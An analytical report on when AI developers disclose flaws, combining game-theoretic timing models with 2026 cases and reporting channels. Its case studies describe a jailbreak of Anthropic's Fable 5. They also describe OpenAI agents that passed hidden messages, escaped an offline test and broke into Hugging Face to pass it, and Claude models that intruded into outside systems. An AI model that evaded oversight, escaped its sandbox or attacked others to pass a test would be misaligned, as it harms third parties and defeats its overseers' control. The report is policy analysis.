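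As news gets faster, the firms can lose the ability to stop early and then regain it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, there is about an 8% chance that the rival would ever stop (odds of 0.09). If a unit of time in the model is a year, the firms can stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, they never stop. When it takes less than 7 months, a firm is willing to stop first.

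Faster news can keep the firms from stopping together because a firm then loses less profit by racing on until it hears that its rival has stopped. Suppose A and B have agreed to stop today, but A races on until it hears that B has stopped. If B never stops, A is better off by about five months of its current profit than if it had kept the agreement. If B does stop, A's extra racing costs it 5.9 years of profit when news takes four years to arrive, but only 3.1 years of profit when news takes one year. B is unlikely to stop, so the small gain is more likely than the large loss. That is enough to make A break the agreement when news takes one year, but not when it takes four. If news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival follows so soon.

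Much of this does not apply to developers waiting for someone to report a flaw they share. The limit under perfect observation and the zones of trust depend on firms wanting to follow each other. When one firm stops, the other has more reason to stop, but when one developer reports a shared flaw, the others have less reason to report it. The limit and the zones are closer to describing an arrangement in which developers trade different findings and each keeps reporting only if the others do. A developer might then refuse to go first because it doubted that its rivals would report theirs in return.

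The assumption that firms can't reverse their decision fits reporting better than development, because a company can resume training a model but can't take back what it has told a rival. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit no longer holds if firms can restart. The temptation to wait for confirmation also applies to a shared flaw, because a developer that would hear of a rival's report immediately can reduce its risk of making an unnecessary report by waiting.

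### When reports are confidential

If reports are confidential, a developer that hears nothing has to consider a fourth explanation, that its rival has already reported the flaw to someone who hasn't passed the report on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, eight of which involve some coordination with other organisations. But it found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

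In the first example, A's estimate of the chance that B had the flaw fell from 60% to 36% after four silent weeks. If A would hear about only half of B's possible reports, the estimate falls only to 51%. In nearly half of the cases where B has the flaw and A has heard nothing, B has already reported it. If A would never hear about a report, its estimate stays at 60% however long the silence lasts.

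In a war of attrition, this can make A report sooner. Waiting saves A the cost of a report only if it hears about B's report in time. At the start, that chance is 7.5% a week instead of 15%, and it would have to be 12.5% to make waiting worthwhile. A therefore reports at once instead of waiting 1.6 weeks. If B has the flaw and reasons the same way, both pay $8 million to report it.

In a preemption game, A's best time to report is still 3.3 weeks, because its timing matters only if B hasn't reported yet. But A may keep checking its finding for weeks without knowing that B has already reported it and won.

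A confidential report also can't set off other companies' disclosures the way Acharya and colleagues describe, because investors and customers don't hear the bad news. The regulator that receives the report may think worse of the companies that have stayed silent, but this gives them a reason to come forward only if they suspect the report exists. The regulator could announce that it has received a report but withhold the details, much as Google Project Zero does for software. Developers would then be less likely to report the same flaw twice, but A would again have a reason to wait for B.

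## Three disclosures of 2026 compared with the models

These predictions can be compared with disclosures made in 2026. In June, Amazon told the US government about a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computers. In December, the two companies jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

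### Amazon and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

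*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest chronology. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

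Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior government officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but doesn't name the companies or describe what they said.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees and people inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

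Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new, stricter classifier. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Its published commitments include giving officials earlier access to new models and telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

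Anthropic suffered most of the harm. Soon after filing to list its shares, it could not sell its two newest models for 18 days, and its customers could not use them, while its rivals kept selling theirs. Amazon was also harmed somewhat, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offered Fable 5 through its own cloud service.

### How serious the jailbreak was, and whether Anthropic refused to act

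Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

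Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic tested what the jailbreak got out of the model, while the officials were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A bypass that yields nothing new can still be evidence that another one might. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It says that government researchers later found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that finding doesn't confirm the comparison with other models.

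The accounts also conflict over whether Anthropic refused a fix. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side says the company had no sign before the warning that the government saw a security threat, and received no details of one on the 1 p.m. call.

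No published record settles what happened on Friday morning, but by Anthropic's own timetable the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., and users lost access only that evening, after the formal order. This strongly supports the complaint that Anthropic would not pause voluntarily. The complaint that it would not fix the jailbreak is weaker, because the fix that satisfied the government took more than two weeks, and nobody could have trained and tested it in an afternoon.

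### A race, an accident or a request for advice

Amazon moved quickly, as the preemption game predicts. The company has its own AI models, and it went to the Treasury Secretary within two days of the release.

Amazon's other actions don't look like those of a company in a race. It told Anthropic first, which gave Anthropic the chance to report the flaw itself and remove any advantage Amazon might gain. Jassy also told Bessent that every leading model worried him, not just Anthropic's. And Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, for illustration, that it owned a tenth of Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion. If the order cut that value by 1%, Amazon would lose almost $1 billion. In the earlier example of a flaw in one company's model, the rival that reported it gained slightly, but a rival that is also a large shareholder could easily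 lose.

The version in which Jassy raised the jailbreak almost by chance fits these facts better, but it comes from two people familiar with Amazon, which has an interest in not looking like an informer. Some of its employees were joking that the company had "snitched". This version also leaves some things unexplained. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its written findings, presumably on purpose, and chance can hardly explain calls from five other companies.

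Amazon's public statement suggests that the government asked for its advice. A spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and declined to discuss details. Officials did direct Jassy to Bessent, and some of them were already looking for a reason to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

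Most likely, Jassy mentioned the jailbreak without planning to, and officials who were already uneasy turned the remark into a formal report. A race might still explain some of the other calls. A company that had found the same bypass and learned that Amazon was talking to the government would have had reason to call before officials asked why it had said nothing. This is speculation, since nobody knows who called or why.

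Anthropic's own behaviour fits the preemption game reasonably well. In the earlier example, a developer with a flawed model reports the flaw only if it thinks a rival is more than 57% likely to do so. Anthropic knew that Amazon had the jailbreak, but Amazon had raised it privately and was one of its largest investors, so Anthropic could reasonably have put the chance much lower. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic told the government about the jailbreak before Jassy did. After June, any developer in the same position would put the chance higher. Anthropic's promise to notify officials quickly is what the model predicts for a company that expects others to report if it doesn't.

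The example fits less well on severity, because in it the company whose model has the flaw knows roughly how much a report will hurt it. Anthropic considered the jailbreak a borderline case, and the government had never before ordered a restriction of this kind on the release of a leading model.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A developer that discloses its own incident cannot hand the task to anyone, but may still worry that someone else will reveal the incident first. OpenAI was in this position in July, after its agents escaped from a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were running with reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no internet access.

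According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when agents in training started leaving one another messages on an internal server for software packages. On May 26, one of the agents reached the internet through that server. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' messages. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

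By July 8 the agents had found new ways to communicate and to get online. Over the following days they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face in search of ways to pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on July 19, and its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face on July 20. On July 21 OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public.

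How long OpenAI took to disclose depends on which date counts as the discovery. It took two days from the alert, 16 days from the opening of the security incident and about eight weeks from the first signs in late May. In August the company acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The timing models cannot account for most of this delay because they treat a developer as a single player that either has a finding or doesn't. In June, some people at OpenAI had seen agents getting around their restrictions, but the people who would later run the response had not heard about it. Nothing suggests that anyone was delaying for strategic reasons. A rival trying to interpret OpenAI's silence that month would have needed to consider that employees of a company can have all the evidence for a finding before anyone there connects it.

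OpenAI was quicker to report an ordinary software bug. By July 8 it had told JFrog, which makes the package server's software, about a flaw that the agents had exploited to gain administrator access. That was 13 days before it disclosed what the agents had been doing. Developers have a familiar routine for reporting bugs to vendors, but nobody at OpenAI had yet recognised the evidence of a dangerous capability in the same events as something to report.

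OpenAI acted quickly once its staff had made the connection, which is consistent with preemption. Hugging Face was already investigating in public and might have traced the agents to OpenAI on its own. A company looks worse when its victim exposes it than when it comes forward. But OpenAI also had to tell Hugging Face what had happened so that Hugging Face could secure its systems. A company with no fear of exposure should have acted just as fast, so the dates are not enough to distinguish these motives.

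The July 21 announcement was also far from complete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It published its full technical report on August 26, the same day as an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that the company still hadn't disclosed. Although a report is a single event in the models, a developer can in practice report the part that others are about to discover and keep deciding about the rest.

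Hugging Face had to contain and investigate an attack that it had done nothing to provoke. For OpenAI, the main effect was slower research, since it locked away the model responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its internal controls. Much of this resulted from the incident rather than from reporting it, so it doesn't belong in the reporting cost c.

### Whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's

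On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were doing security exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

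Anthropic says it began its review in response to the Hugging Face incident. It checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three intrusions, about one in every 47,000 runs. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor any of the affected organisations noticed at the time, but Chan's (2026) *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* says that two organisations hadn't noticed.

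OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's, but not in the way that theories of clustered announcements describe. Anthropic says it had not been holding back bad news and found the intrusions only when it went looking. An outsider would see one announcement soon after another in either case. Only dated internal records could show whether anyone at Anthropic knew about the intrusions before July 21.

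The theory of withheld results may still explain why Anthropic published what it found. Before OpenAI's announcement, a developer could plausibly say it had never thought to check for escaped agents. Afterwards, outsiders could expect every large developer to have checked, which made a bad result harder to hide by staying silent. Anthropic's result was bad, but three intrusions during a misconfigured exercise may have looked mild compared with the compromise of a whole platform. But Anthropic presents itself as safety-minded, and might have published anyway.

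A war-of-attrition model predicts the opposite sequence, in which one developer's report makes the other's unnecessary. That can happen only if both reports are about the same finding. OpenAI's report did not help the three organisations that Claude had entered, because only Anthropic had the records showing that Claude had been there.

### A joint announcement on cryptography

The December case comes closest to a shared finding. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of today's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted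 it on "what to disclose and when".

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing centre, in private talks that began in the summer, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the two companies were still running such tests.

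The secret came out in stages during one week:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| Monday, November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, a separate finding |
| Wednesday, December 2 | US agencies announce that unnamed AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use |
| Thursday, December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms a new and valid discovery, and the Financial Times links it to OpenAI and Anthropic |
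| Saturday, December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their part in a joint statement |

On Wednesday, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) published the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They withheld the technical details, as Project Zero does in its early notices. According to VandeHei, the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected.

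The early announcement caused some confusion. Anthropic had published its unrelated work only two days before, and the NSA left it unclear whether the two were connected, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Matishak and Martin (2026) also report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while on the same day the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

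Investors bore some of the cost. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply while cybersecurity stocks rose sharply, and describes Saturday's coordinated statements as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the earlier muddle. The embargo had failed by then, as *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the joint statement confirmed what the Financial Times had published two days before. CERT/CC's warning about long embargoes with many parties applies to this embargo, which had lasted months and included at least two companies and two governments.

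### How acting together removes the order of moves

When developers announce together, none of them goes first, but whether they stick to the plan depends on how they divide the credit and the burden.

In the preemption example, neither A nor B would gain by reporting alone if both received full credit. After five weeks of checking, a first report is worth $9.2 million and a second $2 million, so if outsiders divide the credit between them, each gets $5.6 million. A can then gain $3.6 million by reporting alone the day before, and because B can expect this, the agreement breaks down. More generally, if a first report is worth F and a second S, dividing the credit gives each developer (F + S)/2. A developer therefore gains (F − S)/2 by breaking the agreement, which is positive at any date when a first report is worth more than a second.

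When each developer would rather wait for the other to report, the joint announcement has to solve a different problem. Suppose reporting alone costs a developer $8 million, but reporting together costs each only $5 million because neither stands out. In the equilibrium where A and B wait at random, each expects to lose $8 million in harm and reporting costs combined, so both do better by signing a joint statement. A would do better still if B reported alone, but the statement needs both signatures. If A refuses to sign, the two return to the waiting game, where A expects to lose $8 million instead of $5 million.

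The companies also said that they would not publish their "exact discovery timelines", as one of several precautions to protect the findings. This also hides which company was first, which makes it easier to keep the credit equal. If readers knew that one had found its weakness in July and the other in October, they could give most of the credit to the first, or ask why it had kept quiet for so long. Without the dates, outsiders also cannot check how promptly either company reported.

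The companies disclosed together only at the last stage, in their joint statement. Each had already reported separately to the government, and no public account shows which did so first. Those private reports mattered more for security than the joint statement because they gave the NSA time to prepare. According to VandeHei, Google had also told officials about its progress, but it did not sign Saturday's statement. On Wednesday, it had been one of eight technology companies that backed the government's call for faster upgrades.

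### Why neither company seems to have waited

If the companies did report promptly, the simple war-of-attrition model doesn't fit this case. Two rivals held similar findings, the harm would fall on everyone, and neither left the reporting to the other. One explanation is that reporting carried little risk. The weaknesses were in mathematics that nobody owns, so reporting them didn't invite an order against the reporter's own product, as reporting a jailbreak would. Both companies may also have learned from the Fable 5 order that it was dangerous to look slow, which could have given each a reason to report first.

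Confidentiality is another possible explanation, because it gives each developer less reason to wait for the other. That version of the model predicts two separate reports to the same government, as happened here. The case would be a better test if the companies had said whether they knew of each other's work, or whether they had found the same weaknesses.

The government responded to the reports by asking the companies to suspend a line of research. A developer that values such research and expects the same request next time may now have a reason to report later or describe its progress more vaguely. Suspending the research would hurt a company more if its rivals carried on.

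Being first to claim public credit does seem to matter when the stakes are lower. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published these findings alone, as it did the theoretical attack in November. It made joint disclosures with its rival only for weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on now, where going public first would have brought more blame than credit if anything went wrong.

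### Findings that stay hidden

These three cases can't show how often developers withhold findings, because all three were disclosed. They would imply about three withheld findings if developers withhold half of what they find, and about 27 if developers withhold 90%.

The public cases also make disclosure look faster than it is. Suppose developers make findings at a steady rate over a year, and each finding stays secret for an average of 12 months, with a constant hazard rate of disclosure. By the end of the year, only 37% of that year's findings will be public, and those will have taken 3.4 months on average. Estimating the average delay from the public cases alone would therefore understate it by more than two thirds, even if every finding came out eventually.

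In each case, someone other than the developer did much to make the matter public. The government's order exposed the Fable 5 jailbreak, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the NSA and the Financial Times went public before the joint statement. Anthropic's disclosure of the three intrusions was the closest to voluntary, but it followed a rival's disclosure. None of these routes would have exposed a finding that left no victim and that no official or competitor knew about.

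There is some direct evidence of hidden findings. In October 2024 about 40 researchers took part in a two-day exercise under a US government testing programme and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the government never published the results. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government withheld them to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so some of the developers may have learned of the flaws, but the public and other companies did not. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, which suggests that officials do not pass on some of the findings they receive.

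Anthropic's review is more informative than any of these examples because it started from a known number of test runs and searched all of them, so it could find incidents that nobody had reported or noticed. But it covers only one company and one kind of incident, and Anthropic chose what to look for. Similar searches at other developers, with outsiders choosing the records, would give a better idea of how many findings are never disclosed.

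## Shared reporting channels and how long they keep a finding confidential

When Amazon took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, it and Anthropic already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel for sharing jailbreaks. That channel could have carried the finding to four other developers but not to any official. A shared channel affects the timing of disclosure through the burden of reporting, who learns of the finding, and what a developer receives if it never reports anything.

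### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director, confirms that all six are party to the agreement of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members share:

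- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, such as the people trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or the ability to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no deadline for passing on a finding and no minimum contribution. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. This makes reporting less risky for a developer, since a rival may not use a jailbreak report in its marketing. The rule is harder to enforce for findings about dangerous capabilities, because engineers who have read what a competitor's unreleased model can do will remember it when they plan their own.

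In the earlier example of six developers with known reporting costs of $8 million and a harm rate of $1 million a week, the first report takes 6.7 weeks on average. If confidentiality and the limits on use cut the cost to $3 million, the average falls to 2.5 weeks. Members also see one another's reports, so they are less likely to duplicate one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no count of findings and no dates, so outsiders can't work out how long members waited. The Forum had earlier alerted researchers at member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. These were easy to share because the companies were publishing them anyway. A finding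 that would embarrass the company reporting it would be a better test of the channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, although it has the most to gain from other companies' reports, because FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in its Grok 4.5 than in any other model tested in July. Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are also outside the channel. The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing with other leading developers, and it was still working on this in May.

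The Frontier Model Forum was also still exploring how to share with governments. It argues that companies would limit what they share if taking part in a sharing channel could require them to report to a regulator. The timing models predict the same when reporting becomes more burdensome, though the argument is also convenient for companies that would rather not report to regulators.

### Channels with a wider reach

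The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain AI agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. They would also have to share information within set periods, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the example of 72 hours for notifying customers. The Linux Foundation opened the draft for comment on August 4 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

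SAFE would also take reports of near misses, in which an agent tries to get past a restriction and fails. The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that these are the most valuable reports, because a failed attempt never makes the news.

SAFE's backers want it to focus on learning rather than blame, but existing legal duties would still apply. A private body can't give a company immunity from lawsuits or regulators, and the detailed records SAFE requires could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Reporting to SAFE might therefore be less embarrassing but legally riskier. SAFE would also publish its recommendations, so companies could use them without joining, which is good for security but gives companies less reason to take part.

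In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool for people who don't work for AI developers. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one report, and the tool sends it into CERT/CC's coordination process, which can notify several developers. A company that receives a jailbreak report directly can keep it from its rivals, but not if CERT/CC has also told them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

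O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint a coordinator to pass reports of dangerous capabilities to defenders, with a lead agency for each kind of risk. Reporting could be compulsory, voluntary or both. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use that ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If reporting were compulsory and the rules defined the capability precisely, the developer could not choose to wait. Voluntary reporting would change only who hears about the capability, unless Congress also gave companies the legal clarity that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

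An executive order of June 2, 2026 also calls for a US clearinghouse. Ten days later, the government used export controls against Fable 5. Before using any federal channel, a developer would want to know whether its own report could lead officials to act against its product. If so, the channel might reach the right people but still discourage developers from reporting.

Rivals cooperate more easily on flaws in other people's software. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Its members include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that reports a bug in open-source code admits nothing about its own model, so it risks little by reporting.

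### When the threat of exclusion keeps members sharing

If a shared channel sends every finding to every developer, each developer has a reason to read the others' reports and never contribute its own. Excluding developers that withhold findings can keep the rest sharing if their findings differ and they expect to keep exchanging them.

Suppose each of n developers has a probability λ of making a finding worth sharing in any given month. Sharing it costs the developer c and saves each of the others b. If the others catch a developer withholding a finding, they exclude it permanently. A payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff today, where δ is slightly less than 1 because companies discount the future and the arrangement might end.

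On average, a member receives λ(n − 1)b a month and spends λc. Its membership from next month onwards is therefore worth

V = (δ/(1 − δ)) × λ × ((n − 1)b − c).

If the others have a probability q of catching a developer that withholds a finding, it does better to share when

c ≤ q × V.

Suppose six developers each make a finding every four months on average, so λ is 0.25 a month. Sharing a finding costs the developer $8 million and lets each of the other five start on a fix three weeks earlier. At a harm rate of $1 million a week, that saves them $3 million each, or $15 million in total. With δ = 0.98, V is 49 × 0.25 × (15 − 8), or about $86 million. Each developer then shares as long as the chance of getting caught withholding a finding is at least 9.3%.

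With only four developers, that chance would have to be at least 65%. With three, sharing never pays, because each report costs $8 million and saves the other two a total of only $6 million. Adding developers therefore strengthens this arrangement, whereas in the waiting game it can delay the first report.

Even so, a member that withholds findings is hard to catch. The others might notice that a jailbreak has suddenly stopped working on its model, or learn from an investigation months later that the member already knew about a flaw.

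The threat of exclusion is also weakest against the developers with the most to contribute. Suppose one of the six is better at testing and makes a finding every two months. It saves $3.75 million a month from the others' reports but spends $4 million on its own, so it would rather leave. If it also has stronger safeguards, it saves less from each report it receives and has even more reason to leave.

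Members might not carry out the threat in any case. Excluding a developer leaves its users exposed, and attackers whom the other models refuse can turn to its model instead. A milder penalty would be to give non-contributors each finding L weeks after everyone else. A non-contributor then loses (n − 1) × d × L for every c it saves, so contributing can pay only if

L > c/((n − 1)d),

which is 1.6 weeks in the example with six developers. A delay of one week would be too short to persuade anyone. A delay of two weeks would work if the others caught at least a third of withheld findings.

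Economists studied this problem when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But without some further incentive, each firm tries to benefit from the others' spending and breaks the agreement to share. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing is more valuable when firms' products are more similar. In the earlier calculation from Tsoy's model, similarity instead increased the profit from keeping a repair secret. Both can be true, because similarity can make an alliance more valuable to its members as a group while also increasing each member's temptation to cheat.

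The Forum's agreement excludes only non-member companies. Its published terms give members that contribute information no advantage over members that only receive it.

### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and officials also need to agree on which findings are urgent. They had no common scale during the dispute over Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on four scores:

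- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

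The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November, uses much the same four factors and scores each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware explains that a 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A 3 for scope means the technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. The Forum advises against relying on this first version while it collects comments, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so developers still have no agreed way to grade a jailbreak for biological weapons.

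An agreed severity scale could lead companies to report sooner by making the response more predictable. If officials trusted a low grade, they would have less reason to order a product off the market, so companies would risk less by reporting. A scale also makes it harder for a company racing to report a rival's flaw to exaggerate its severity, because the recipient can check each score.

A finding's grade depends on who assigns it and what the scale leaves out. Because other companies' models matched the jailbroken Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale. The officials worried about what another bypass might release, but that concern would have counted only if reviewers had used their discretion to raise the level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals against a developer's grades, and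 want developers to publish how often their leaders overrule those experts.

Both scales also give a developer a new reason to wait, because they measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of grading. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

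Suppose reporting a jailbreak costs a developer $8 million while its grade is high and $3 million once the grade has dropped. If h is the hazard rate for a new public model lowering the grade, waiting a week saves about h × $5 million on average. If the jailbreak does $1 million of harm a week, the developer does better to wait when h is above 20% a week. Grading every jailbreak against the tools available on the day it was discovered would remove this incentive, but outsiders seldom know that date.

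Keeping a jailbreak secret also lowers its grade. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full discoverability score once it is public. If a rule required developers to report only jailbreaks above a certain grade, some jailbreaks might stay below it until they leaked, when a report would be too late to give anyone a head start.

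### Contracts that keep a finding with one developer

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models may have to choose which company to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the companies' programs and sign non-disclosure agreements to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications.

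Neither program clearly allows a researcher to warn a second developer. Once the researcher has signed the agreement and submitted the jailbreak, the first developer may be the only party free to share it, and it has the same reasons to wait as any developer that finds a flaw in a rival's model. A bounty can therefore speed up reporting to one company but delay it to the others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there are good reasons to keep the prompts themselves secret until every affected company has a fix. But they want the agreements to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks already works much like this. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, and researchers may tell other vendors and can publish once they have agreed on a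 date with Anthropic. The channel covers only cyberattacks and pays nothing, so someone with a valuable cyber jailbreak must choose between it and a paid program that restricts what they can say.

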